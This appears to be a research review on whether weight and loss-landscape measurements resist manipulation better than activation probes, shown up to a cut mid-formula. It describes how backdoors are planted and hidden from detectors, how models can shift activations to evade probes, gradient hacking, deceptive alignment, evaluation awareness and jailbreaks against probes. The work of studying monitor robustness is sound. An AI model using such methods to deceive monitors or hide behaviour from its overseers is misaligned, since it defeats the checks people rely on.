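# Whether weight and loss-landscape measurements resist manipulation better than activation probes

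## What is measured and who could manipulate it

Researchers can study what an AI model has learned by looking inside it as well as by reading its answers. Activation probes use the model's internal state while it processes text. Weight measurements use the model's stored numbers, and loss-landscape measurements track how its error grows when those numbers shift slightly. Developers would like to use both activation probes and the weight-based measurements as safety evidence, so it matters whether a model, or a person who controls its training, could change the results, and whether that is harder for one group than for the other.

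### Weights, activations and checkpoints

A language model is a neural network, a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations whose results depend on a long list of adjustable numbers called the weights, $w$. As the network processes an input $x$, such as a prompt, each layer of operations produces a vector of numbers, called the activations, and passes it to the next layer. $h(x; w)$ denotes the activations at one chosen layer. The activations change with every prompt, while the weights stay the same.

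Training sets the weights. The loss $L(w; D)$ is the network's average error on a dataset $D$; for a language model, the error is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists, weight by weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Training takes many small steps against the gradient:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla L(w_t; D_t)$$

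Here $D_t$ is the batch of data at step $t$ and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one step. After a long first stage on general text, developers usually fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller dataset that demonstrates the behaviour they want. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which the model acts and training makes the rewarded actions more likely.

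### Why developers want evidence from checkpoints

A low loss does not show how the network achieves it. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that two networks can do equally well on the training data while computing their outputs in essentially different ways, and can then behave differently on new inputs. Safety researchers worry most about the case described in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025), in which a model that pretends to be aligned (to do what its developers intend) matches an aligned model throughout training and starts to misbehave after deployment. This is usually called deceptive alignment. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) uses the broader word "scheming" for any covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, in training or outside it.

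Behavioural tests are weak evidence about such a model if it can tell when it is being tested. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, in particular that someone is training or testing it. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides it into five levels. The lowest is the model recognising that it is an AI, and the highest is modelling its own behaviour. The three levels between them are telling an evaluation from real use, understanding its training procedure and reward signals, and reasoning about how its outputs will affect its future modification.

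Current models can, to some extent, tell evaluation from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from ordinary deployment. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random deployment one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each closed-source family the newest model did best. The study measured how well models can do this when asked, not whether they raise the question themselves. Li and colleagues also cite an Anthropic figure showing that verbalised awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A measurement that works on an early checkpoint may therefore be applied to a rather different model later in the same run.

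Developers have a practical need for better evidence of alignment. OpenAI's August 2026 announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations to gather more evidence of alignment. During such a pause, a developer has checkpoints and must decide whether to continue training. Balesni and colleagues sketch one argument that checkpoints could support. Researchers would first identify properties of models in training that have led to scheming before, and then show that the new model lacks them. Balesni and colleagues give this argument only a supporting role because they consider the science behind it too young. The argument is also weak if the model can shape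 the properties being measured.

### Three kinds of signal

An activation probe is a function $s(h(x; w))$. In the simplest case, it turns a weighted sum of the activations into a score between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weighting to labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, and then apply the probe to new inputs one at a time. The activations contain other information about $x$ besides the property of interest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear readout can separate test-like from deployment-like inputs at some layers in every model examined, and that post-training (the training stages after the first long one) sharpens the separation. So the activations that a deception probe reads may also encode whether the input looks like a test. That information could help a model manipulate the probe's score, but this result doesn't prove that any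 model uses it that way.

A loss-landscape measurement is a function $S(w; D)$. The name comes from a picture in which every possible setting of the weights is a point on a map and the loss is the height of the ground there. Training ends at some low point, and the measurement describes the terrain around it on the dataset $D$. One version records how sharply the ground curves in each direction, using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Another is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which researchers estimate by sampling weights near the trained ones. Hoogland explains it by volume. Take all nearby weight settings whose loss lies within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, their volume shrinks roughly like

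$$V(\epsilon) \approx c \, \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. With $\lambda = 1$, halving the tolerance halves the volume; with $\lambda = 10$, it cuts the volume about a thousandfold. A low value means a broad basin and, in this theory, a simpler solution.

A weight statistic is a function $S(w)$ of the stored weights alone, and it often compares two sets of weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) starts from the difference $\Delta W = W - W_{\text{ref}}$ between a matrix in a suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted one, which is the change fine-tuning made to that matrix. The method runs the trusted model once, to set up a frame of reference, and never runs the suspect model.

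| Signal | Function | What goes in | Does the model under study run? | On which inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | $s(h(x; w))$ | Activations at a chosen layer | Yes | Each input that someone wants to judge |
| Loss-landscape measurement | $S(w; D)$ | The loss at and around the trained weights | Yes, many times | The chosen dataset $D$ |
| Weight statistic | $S(w)$ | Stored weights, often from two checkpoints | No | None |

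Of the measurements in the table, only the weight statistic uses no inputs. The LLC and the Hessian describe a point in weight space, but relative to $D$; Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that the LLC depends on the distribution that generates the data. This suggests some caution about grouping the loss landscape with the weights and contrasting both with activations, as people tend to do.

### Who could move the reading

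The model itself could manipulate a measurement while it runs. Its weights are fixed at that point and only the input varies, so "manipulation" here means that the weights implement a computation which recognises a test and puts the activations into a different state from the one they would have in real use. This can affect a probe, because $x$ appears in its formula, but not a weight statistic, because nothing the model computes during a run alters the numbers an auditor reads from a stored file. The point about weight statistics is close to a truism, but it is the best reason to hope that weights resist manipulation better. Loss-landscape measurements are an intermediate case. The model processes $D$ and might recognise it, but the result depends on the loss at many slightly altered versions of the model, and it is much less obvious how the model could control those losses.

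The model might also deliberately influence how training changes its weights, a hypothesis called gradient hacking. Its outputs affect the gradient, which determines the next weights. In reinforcement learning it has more influence because, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out, its actions also help produce the data it trains on. A model that avoided certain actions would never receive reward or penalty for them. All three functions contain $w$, so this influence could affect any of them. However, moving a particular statistic in a chosen direction is much harder than influencing future behaviour, and would seem to require the higher levels of situational awareness and considerable control.

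A person who controls training or can edit the weights can manipulate a measurement far more directly. The standard experiment uses a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present in the input. In Khilar's example, a model answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but agrees with the user when the phrase "Quartz ledger:" precedes the question. On two small models, Khilar's weight statistic ranked a piece of the trigger as its top candidate in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. To simulate an attacker, Khilar then added the statistic to the training loss as a penalty. The method failed on all eight models trained this way, while the backdoors worked as well as before and accuracy on ordinary questions did not drop. Some trace of the trigger remained in individual matrices, where it still ranked first.

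Here is a signal that the running model cannot touch and that a person can defeat for free. The reverse also happens. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, looked for the same planted backdoors by comparing a suspect with its base model (the model from which someone fine-tuned it) in weights, activations and outputs. A penalty that keeps the suspect close to the base model on ordinary prompts hid the backdoors from the activation and output comparisons, while the weight comparison still found them. Reordering the units inside a layer, with their connections reordered to match, leaves every output the same but hid the backdoors from the weight comparison. (These activation comparisons average over generic text and involve no trained probe, so the result does not transfer to probes without further argument.)

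In principle, a signal that withstood manipulation by any person would also withstand manipulation by the model, because a person with full control could build any weights that the model could reach by steering its training. But experiments test particular attacks, and resistance to one attack is weak evidence of resistance to another. Which manipulator matters most depends on the setting. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model from a public hub has to worry about the person who uploaded it. A developer who measures its own checkpoints mostly has to worry about the model, unless it has an insider problem or has itself trained against the measurement.

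### Missing a behaviour without interference

A signal can also fail without tampering. This failure, called blindness, is easy to confuse with manipulation because the auditor gets the same reassuring reading in both cases.

If a backdoored model processes ordinary prompts almost exactly as its base model does, a probe run only on those prompts will find almost nothing, even if the model doesn't recognise the probe. Weight statistics can also miss backdoors. Khilar discusses an earlier method that looks for trigger words by measuring how far fine-tuning moved each word's embedding, the vector that represents the word at the network's input. On Khilar's models, this method would give a reading of exactly zero because fine-tuning left the embedding table frozen. A measurement can also pick up something other than a backdoor. When Khilar ranked all tokens (words and word fragments) by how strongly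 the weight difference acts on them, two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model gave rankings that correlated at 0.78. Most of the raw score came from the base model.

The distinction between blindness and manipulation affects what an experiment can establish. A method that finds backdoors nobody tried to hide from it is not blind to that kind of backdoor, but its resistance to manipulation remains untested. More varied inputs or a look at more layers may fix blindness permanently, whereas an attacker can adapt to the improved method. In practice the two problems overlap, because an easy way to manipulate a signal is to move the behaviour to where the signal would not reveal it anyway. The penalty that Petrowitsch and colleagues applied on ordinary prompts does this by removing the trace on ordinary text that the activation comparison needs.

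### Backdoored models as test cases

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from backdoored models, because scoring a detection method requires a model whose hidden behaviour is already known, and experimenters know what they planted. Planting the behaviour also allows proper controls. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Comparing the two models showed that two of their apparent detections were false.

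*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), links backdoors to hidden goals by analogy. A deceptively aligned model corresponds to the backdoored model, a robustly aligned one to the original, and the clue that training is over to the trigger. ARC acknowledges two limits to the analogy. An adversary makes a backdoored model, while a deceptively aligned one would come out of ordinary training. The deceptively aligned model's trigger would also depend on its own reasoning about its situation, rather than being a fixed phrase.

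Planted behaviours may therefore be unusually easy to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that planted backdoors stood out from benign models by wide margins, while topic censorship in released Chinese models gave a detectable but modest signal. People presumably trained that censorship in as well, so even this comparison is only partial evidence about goals that nobody intended. Detection rates on backdoors probably overstate how easily such goals would be found.

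The more serious gap is that a backdoored model's behaviour was hidden by the person who trained it. The model did not choose to hide the behaviour and is not trying to protect it. Experiments on such models can therefore show what a signal misses and which human attacks defeat it, but they give only indirect evidence about a model that works against the measurement on its own initiative. Even if a human attacker defeats a signal, such a model might not be able to, because the attacker could compute the statistic and train against it, and the model may have no way to do the same. ARC describes the underlying difficulty in its formal work, where an adversary without constraints always wins and any particular constraint researchers impose may be unrealistic.

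## Activation probes and their dependence on inputs

Activation probes started out as a research tool. Between about 2016 and 2019, researchers trained classifiers on the activations of language networks to find out whether a layer held information such as a word's syntactic category or the length of the sentence (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Developers now use the same technique to monitor models, which is harder because the probe's output has to stay correct on inputs its builder never saw, possibly including inputs that the model can distinguish and treats differently.

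### Fitting a probe and setting its threshold

Training a probe requires labelled examples. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) use a fairly typical method in *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone*. They train each probe to detect one of 60 concepts, such as sarcasm or physics, using 150 short synthetic passages that express the concept and others drawn from the remaining concepts. They run the model on each passage and record the activations at one layer, about three quarters of the way through the network. The layer produces one vector per token, so they average these vectors over the passage to get a single vector $h$.

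Logistic regression then looks for a direction $v$ and an offset $b$ that make the score

$$s(h) = \sigma(v \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

close to 1 on passages with the concept and close to 0 on the rest. The product $v \cdot h$ measures how far the activation points along the probe direction, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If $\ell_i$ is 1 for a passage with the concept and 0 otherwise, the fit minimises

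$$-\sum_i \big[\, \ell_i \log s(h_i) + (1 - \ell_i) \log (1 - s(h_i)) \,\big]$$

which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. Only $v$ and $b$ change during the fit; the model's own weights stay as they were.

To turn the score into a decision, the builder needs a threshold $\tau$. The builder usually chooses it by fixing the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that the probe flags. This means scoring a set of harmless inputs, setting $\tau$ so that only 1% of them exceed it, and reporting what share of the real cases the probe catches at that threshold. The rate has to be low because real cases are rare. If a million requests include 100 harmful ones, a 1% false positive rate produces about 10,000 false alarms, or 100 for every harmful request. Researchers also report AUROC, the ranking score that *EvalDetectBench* used, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It runs from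 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. Keenan and colleagues' probes reached about 0.99 on passages held back from training, though short texts on distinct topics are close to the easiest version of this task.

A probe's threshold is reliable only to the extent that later inputs resemble those used to set it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) tested a linear probe that keeps a running average along the prompt and reports its highest value. At a threshold chosen on short prompts, the probe wrongly flagged 1% of short coding requests. It wrongly flagged 14% when requests from the same set were surrounded by hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code. The model and probe were unchanged, but a longer prompt gives the running average more chances to cross the threshold.

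### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the chosen layer has two units, and logistic regression on honest and deceptive answers has given $v = (2, 1)$ and $b = -4$. An honest answer with $h = (0.5, 1)$ gives $v \cdot h + b = -2$ and a score of 0.12. A deceptive answer with $h = (2, 2)$ gives $+2$ and a score of 0.88. If the threshold for a 1% false positive rate is 0.70, the probe flags only the deceptive answer.

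Now suppose that the later layers, which turn this activation into words, use only the second unit. The first unit happened to be higher in the deceptive training examples, and logistic regression gave it a large weight because it helped to separate the labels. Suppose also that the model's weights implement a context detector $g(x; w)$, which equals 1 when the input looks like a test and 0 otherwise, and which adds a fixed vector $u$ to the activation:

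$$h(x; w) = h_0(x; w) + g(x; w)\, u$$

The quantity inside $\sigma$ then changes by $g(x; w)\,(v \cdot u)$. With $u = (-1, 0)$, the change is $-2$. On a test-like input, the deceptive answer's activation moves from $(2, 2)$ to $(1, 2)$, its score falls to 0.50, and the probe does not flag it. The second unit stays at 2, so the model still gives the same deceptive answer.

The same weights compute both the behaviour and the activation that the probe reads, but logistic regression does not force the probe to use the part of the activation that the behaviour depends on. This is one reason to be careful, as Barez and colleagues urge, when drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network. A probe establishes that a property was readable on the training inputs, but not that the model uses the property in that form or that the property will look the same on other inputs.

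Linear readouts can separate test-like from deployment-like inputs, so something like $g$ already exists and nobody has to design it. Whether it disturbs a given probe depends on $v \cdot u$. A layer's output in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions. Two random directions in a space of that size are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.016, so an accidental disturbance would probably be small. But training does not produce random directions, so the overlap has to be measured for each probe.

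A builder who suspected the problem could add deceptive answers from deployment-like inputs to the training set, and logistic regression would then give the first unit less weight. This works if someone can label those answers correctly. These examples are the hardest to get for a model that deceives only when its inputs suggest that nobody is checking. Other activation-based methods, such as detectors that flag unusual activations, also depend on $x$.

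### Experiments on control

The example shows that a shift is possible in principle. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can produce such a shift when asked. They borrowed the design from neurofeedback, in which a person watches a live readout of their brain activity and learns to change it.

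They used half of a set of 1,200 short first-person sentences about moral or immoral acts to find directions in each layer's activations. One direction, in effect a morality probe, came from a logistic regression that separates moral from immoral acts. The others were principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, ranked by how much they vary. Most of these have no clear meaning. They labeled each remaining sentence 1 if its average activation along the chosen direction was above the median and 0 if it was below. They then showed the model a prompt with up to 256 labeled sentences, without explaining what the labels meant.

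In the reporting task, the model had to predict the label of a new sentence. In the explicit control task, it had to write a sentence that imitated label 1 or label 0. The implicit control task gave the same instruction, but the experimenters supplied the sentence, picked at random, so the model could not succeed by choosing suitable words. They measured control by Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_1 - \bar{a}_0}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

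where $\bar{a}_1$ and $\bar{a}_0$ are the average projections onto the target direction under the two instructions and $s_{\text{pooled}}$ is their pooled standard deviation. A $d$ of 0 means that the instruction made no difference. At 0.5, two bell-shaped distributions still overlap by about 80%.

Ji-An and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models could shift their activations in both control tasks, but the effect was much smaller when the experimenters supplied the sentence, and near zero in early layers. The effect grew with depth and model size, and was larger in Llama than in Qwen models of similar size. The morality direction was the easiest to control, followed by the early principal components and then the late ones. Aiming at one of the first 32 components moved that component more than the average component, but this was no longer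 true from the 128th onwards. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that the controllable part of the activation space has between 32 and 128 dimensions.

Models could control only a small part of the activation space, but the most controllable directions were those with a clear meaning, which are the ones probe builders want. Ji-An and colleagues sensibly recommend that monitors use directions that models control less well, but this advice is hard to follow when a probe has to detect something as meaningful as deception.

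Experiments have also shown, as Keenan and colleagues report, that models can learn to lower a probe's score while the behaviour remains.

### How much control the results show

Two later studies dispute what Ji-An and colleagues found. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether a model needs its own activations to solve the reporting task. They randomly shuffled the moral labels before fitting the morality direction. This still produced a definite direction in the model's activations, but its meaning could no longer be inferred from the text. The model's accuracy at reporting the direction's labels fell to nearly what it would get by always guessing the more common label. For the principal components, a simple classifier that saw only the word vectors, before the network had processed them, did as well as the model or better. Singh and colleagues did not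 repeat the control experiments, but they argue that those results are equally consistent with ordinary control over what a model writes.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) make this objection to the control tasks in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. A model that sees kind sentences labelled 1 can write another kind sentence, and a morality probe will respond to the words. Anyone reading the prompt could do the same. The paper extends the argument to the implicit task, in which the experimenters insert the sentence. The model may still be preparing to write something kind, and this preparation could show in the activations alongside the effect of the inserted sentence.

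Aoki and colleagues then kept the model's text constant by having it repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score from 0 to 100, with no hint that the score came from a probe on its activations. Some sessions rewarded a high probe output, some rewarded a low one, and some gave random scores. They ran this test on four Llama and Qwen models, with probes for sentiment, moral acceptability and truth at five depths. They then compared the sessions that rewarded high output with those that rewarded low output, using the probe's output and the model's own classification of the sentence on the final turn.

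Of the 120 comparisons, 45 showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction, and every effect was below 0.5. The significant differences were concentrated in the sentiment data (24 of 40 comparisons) and in one model, Qwen3-8B (19 of 30). The larger Qwen3-32B had only 6 in 30, which does not fit the earlier study, where the effect grew with model size. In the sentiment sessions, the probe's output at the middle layer also drifted upwards under all three kinds of feedback, including random scores.

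Aoki and colleagues read this as a lack of reliable control, and suggest that current models may be less able to hide from activation-based oversight than the earlier work implied. But forty-five results remained significant after correction for multiple testing, so control seems weak and uneven rather than absent. The test was also hard, because the probes were right only 73% of the time on average, so the score was noisy to learn from. Aoki and colleagues note that failure on their task does not rule out the ability.

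The disagreement is mainly about whether models have privileged access to their activations, meaning information about them that an outside reader of the text could not recover. A probe can go wrong even if models lack this access. In the implicit task, the probe's reading moved while the text stayed fixed. Aoki and colleagues dispute only the cause of that movement. If it moved because the model was preparing a different sentence, a monitor would still misread the current one. They also discuss a 2025 result by Jack Lindsey in which models, while writing a fixed sentence, changed how closely their activations matched an unrelated word when told to think about that word or to avoid it. Privileged access would matter for a model trying to move a probe whose target it could not guess, but the target of a deception probe is easy to guess.

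In all these control experiments, however, an instruction or a score prompted the model to try, so they are evidence about ability but not about unprompted behavior. The ability may also be changing. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) found that models released since early 2024 show increasingly strong signs of using their own confidence when deciding how to act, although the ability is coarse and depends on context. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* and *In-Context Neurofeedback* both used open models of at most 70 billion parameters, so their effect sizes may not apply to the strongest current systems.

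### Accuracy and use in deployed systems

Probes remain attractive despite all this, largely because they add little computation. The model computes its activations anyway, whereas having a second language model read every conversation could double the computation. Unlike a measurement of a whole checkpoint, a probe also scores each input separately, so a developer can use it to block one request or send one conversation to a reviewer.

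Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect users asking for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that now run in user-facing versions of Gemini. They chose each threshold to minimise a weighted error, in which wrongly flagging ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as missing an attack, rather than fixing the false positive rate. The table gives error rates at those thresholds for a plain linear probe that averages over the prompt, for the probe they selected, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash classifying the prompt directly. The selected probe scores stretches of ten tokens and keeps the highest score, so that averaging over a long prompt does not hide a harmful sentence.

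| Test inputs | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless, wrongly flagged** | | | |
| Short coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short, legitimate security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long coding prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks, missed** | | | |
| Short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests hidden in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
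| Conversations that turn harmful gradually | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Short requests with known jailbreaks applied | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Short requests rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe had an overall weighted error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for the language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the roughly 8% of cases where the probe was unsure to Gemini 2.5 Flash worked better than using either alone, although the error bars are wide. These results cover only cyber misuse and do not carry over to deception, where good labels are much harder to get.

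The last two rows also show input dependence outside the laboratory. Jailbreaks are changes to a prompt, such as an added suffix, that get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Kramár and colleagues applied known jailbreaks to the same short requests that the probes had already scored in plain form. The linear probe's miss rate rose from 14% to 70%, while the selected probe's fell from 9% to 2%. Rewriting the requests as stories raised the selected probe's miss rate to 42%, and the researchers checked that the model's responses to the rewritten requests were still harmful. The weights and the probe stayed fixed in each case, so the change in wording alone moved the score.

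Here the attacker is a user who controls only the prompt. Kramár and colleagues report that even against users, their improvements do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The deployment record supports using probes as a low-compute first filter for requests, but it does not show how they would perform if the model itself were the source of the manipulation.

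## Weight statistics and weight changes between checkpoints

Computing a weight statistic does not involve running the model, so the model cannot react to the test. This helps only if the weights contain information about behaviour, and the most obvious place to look for that information is a poor source.

### Norms and classifiers for a single checkpoint

The simplest statistic for one checkpoint measures how large its weights are. The Frobenius norm of a weight matrix $W$ is

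$$\|W\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}^2}$$

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, found that the average norm of a model's matrices did not separate backdoored image classifiers from clean ones. Backdoored models might be expected to have larger norms because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. But in models from a US government series of backdoor-detection contests, the two groups overlapped so heavily that accuracy was 0.5, no better than chance, at the threshold where missed backdoors and false alarms are equally common.

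Some algebra suggests why. If training a backdoor adds $\Delta W$ to a matrix, the new norm is given by

$$\|W + \Delta W\|_F^2 = \|W\|_F^2 + 2\langle W, \Delta W\rangle + \|\Delta W\|_F^2$$

where $\langle W, \Delta W\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. That term is negative when the change runs against the existing weights, so a backdoor can shrink a norm as well as enlarge it. Training on the ordinary task moves the norm too. The norms still contain some information: a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) reached an accuracy of 0.64 on unseen models when it received the norm of every matrix separately. Huster and colleagues admit that they have no strong justification for why these features should work.

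Their own detector uses the individual weights. Like many activation probes, it is a logistic regression, but each training example is a whole model labelled clean or backdoored. Each model can have tens of millions of weights, far more than there are labelled models, so they test how well each weight alone ranks the backdoored models above the clean ones and keep the 1,000 weights whose rankings are furthest from chance. Where all the models began as copies of one base model, they first subtract the base model's weights. In the contest round where the average norm was useless, this classifier reached an AUROC of 0.99.

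The method works less well on models that started from different random weights. Reordering the units inside a layer doesn't change what the network computes, so the weight at position 500 in one model may not correspond to the weight at position 500 in another. Huster and colleagues therefore sort the values in each matrix, which discards their positions. On networks trained from random weights to recognise handwritten digits, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87. On a set of fine-tuned image classifiers, it lowered the AUROC from 1.0 to 0.80, probably because positions carry information when all the models start from the same weights.

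Sorting also protects against one kind of manipulation. Petrowitsch and colleagues hid backdoors from a weight comparison by reordering units, but reordering cannot affect a statistic that ignores order. The defender loses some accuracy by sorting.

### Backdoor contests and detectors that do not transfer

The contests belonged to TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the rounds worked. Each round concerned one kind of task, such as classifying images or answering questions about a text. The evaluators trained a population of models, roughly half of them with backdoors, and usually divided it into training, test and holdout sets. They published the training set with labels so that teams could build detectors. The test set stayed on government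 servers, where a team could submit a detector as packaged software about every twelve hours and see its score. Teams could raise their test scores by trial and error without improving their detectors in general, so the evaluators used the holdout set to measure this.

They built 19,264 models for these sets over the programme. In later rounds they published fewer training models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored, to encourage detectors that did not depend on a large sample from one population.

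The table gives AUROC scores for two weight-based detectors. The first, built by a team at the International Computer Science Institute, feeds norms, singular values and other summary statistics to a classifier. The second is the linear classifier. The last column gives the score of the best competing leaderboard entry, using any method, when Huster and colleagues wrote.

| Round and task | Summary statistics (Reese and colleagues) | Linear classifier (Huster and colleagues) | Best competing entry |
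|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12, malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17, malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18, malware detection | 0.72 | – | – |

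Round 13 matters most for safety work. Its test models came from a different distribution than its training models and had different triggers, and the linear classifier did no better than chance. According to Huster and colleagues, only one technique scored above 0.8. It used trigger inversion, which runs the model and works backwards to find an input that activates the backdoor. The classifier had learned differences between clean and backdoored training models that did not carry over to the test models.

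Some transfer between trigger types is possible. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks on pictures of clothing with two types of trigger, fitted the classifier on one type and tested it on the other. The AUROC was between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorting and between 0.45 and 0.63 without it. But the networks in each test shared a task and an architecture. Reese and colleagues found that a detection technique that works for one type of model often fails for another, and that teams had to do significant work each time they moved to a new domain.

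The summary-statistics detector also became less accurate as the models grew, with the dataset and trigger type held constant. Reese and colleagues suggest that a backdoor can be spread over many small weight changes in a large model but requires bigger changes in a small one. They warn against reading too much into the trend, because a larger model supplies more features, so the classifier needs more labelled models to avoid fitting noise, and because different architectures are not strictly comparable. Khilar cites a similar result from other work, in which a detector for backdoored fine-tunes scored 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.65 on models with 7 billion. The strongest current systems are probably far larger than either.

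These scores all come from tests on planted backdoors, in sets of models whose labels the evaluators knew. The evaluators trained models from random weights where they could, partly because backdoors are much easier to detect when many models are fine-tuned from one source. An auditor who has the source model can subtract its weights from a fine-tuned model's weights and examine the difference.

### What the difference between two checkpoints contains

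Let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the same matrix at an earlier and a later checkpoint, and let $\Delta W = W_2 - W_1$. If an activation $a$ enters the layer, the later matrix produces

$$W_2\, a = W_1\, a + \Delta W\, a$$

so $\Delta W\, a$ is exactly what the intervening training added to the output for that activation. The singular value decomposition splits the change into simple pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \Delta W\, a = \sum_i \sigma_i\, (v_i \cdot a)\, u_i$$

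The vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ have length 1, and the singular values $\sigma_i$ run from largest to smallest. Each piece responds to the input direction $v_i$, its right singular vector, and changes the output in the direction $u_i$, its left singular vector, with strength $\sigma_i$. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares $v_i$ to a key, which selects a feature of the input, and $u_i$ to a value, which determines what happens to the output.

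Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and suppose the checkpoints are

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2.2 & 1.6 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The difference has a single piece, which makes it a rank-one change:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 1.6 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = 2 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

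Here $\sigma = 2$, $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The activation $(0.6, 0.8)$ equals $v$, so $v \cdot a = 1$ and the output moves by $(2, 0)$, from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(2.6, 0.8)$. The activation $(0.8, -0.6)$ is perpendicular to $v$, so both checkpoints produce the same output for it. If a trigger phrase produced the first activation and ordinary prompts produced only the second, the weight change would be a backdoor with no effect on ordinary prompts.

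If $v$ is instead $(0.8, -0.6)$ and everything else stays the same, the new difference has the same norm, 2, and the same singular value, but it acts on the activations that the old one had no effect on. The size of a weight change therefore does not show which inputs it affects. That information is in the right singular vectors, which are unlabeled lists of numbers.

Attackers can install backdoors in nearly this way. Reese and colleagues describe Rank-One Model Editing, which treats a layer as a lookup table and changes one entry by editing the matrix directly, without fine-tuning. BadEdit, a backdoor method built on it, needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. On language models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, its backdoors often had success rates near 100%, and ordinary performance fell negligibly.

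### Reading a trigger from the difference

Khilar's statistic, which recovered a piece of the trigger from 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, is one way of giving the input directions a meaning. It asks how strongly $\Delta W$ acts on each token in the vocabulary. To find out what activation a token produces at a given layer, Khilar runs the trusted base model on the token after five neutral sentence openings, such as "In the year", and averages. Call the result $x_k$ for token $k$. The raw score is the length of $\Delta W x_k$, averaged over the matrices that receive the layer's input, and for each matrix

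$$\|\Delta W x_k\|^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\, (v_i \cdot x_k)^2$$

A token scores high when its activation lies along the right singular vectors with large singular values.

Most of the raw score reflects the base model, so Khilar compares it with the scores that the same token gets from clean fine-tunes. If $\mu_k$ and $s_k$ are the average and the standard deviation of those scores, the final score is

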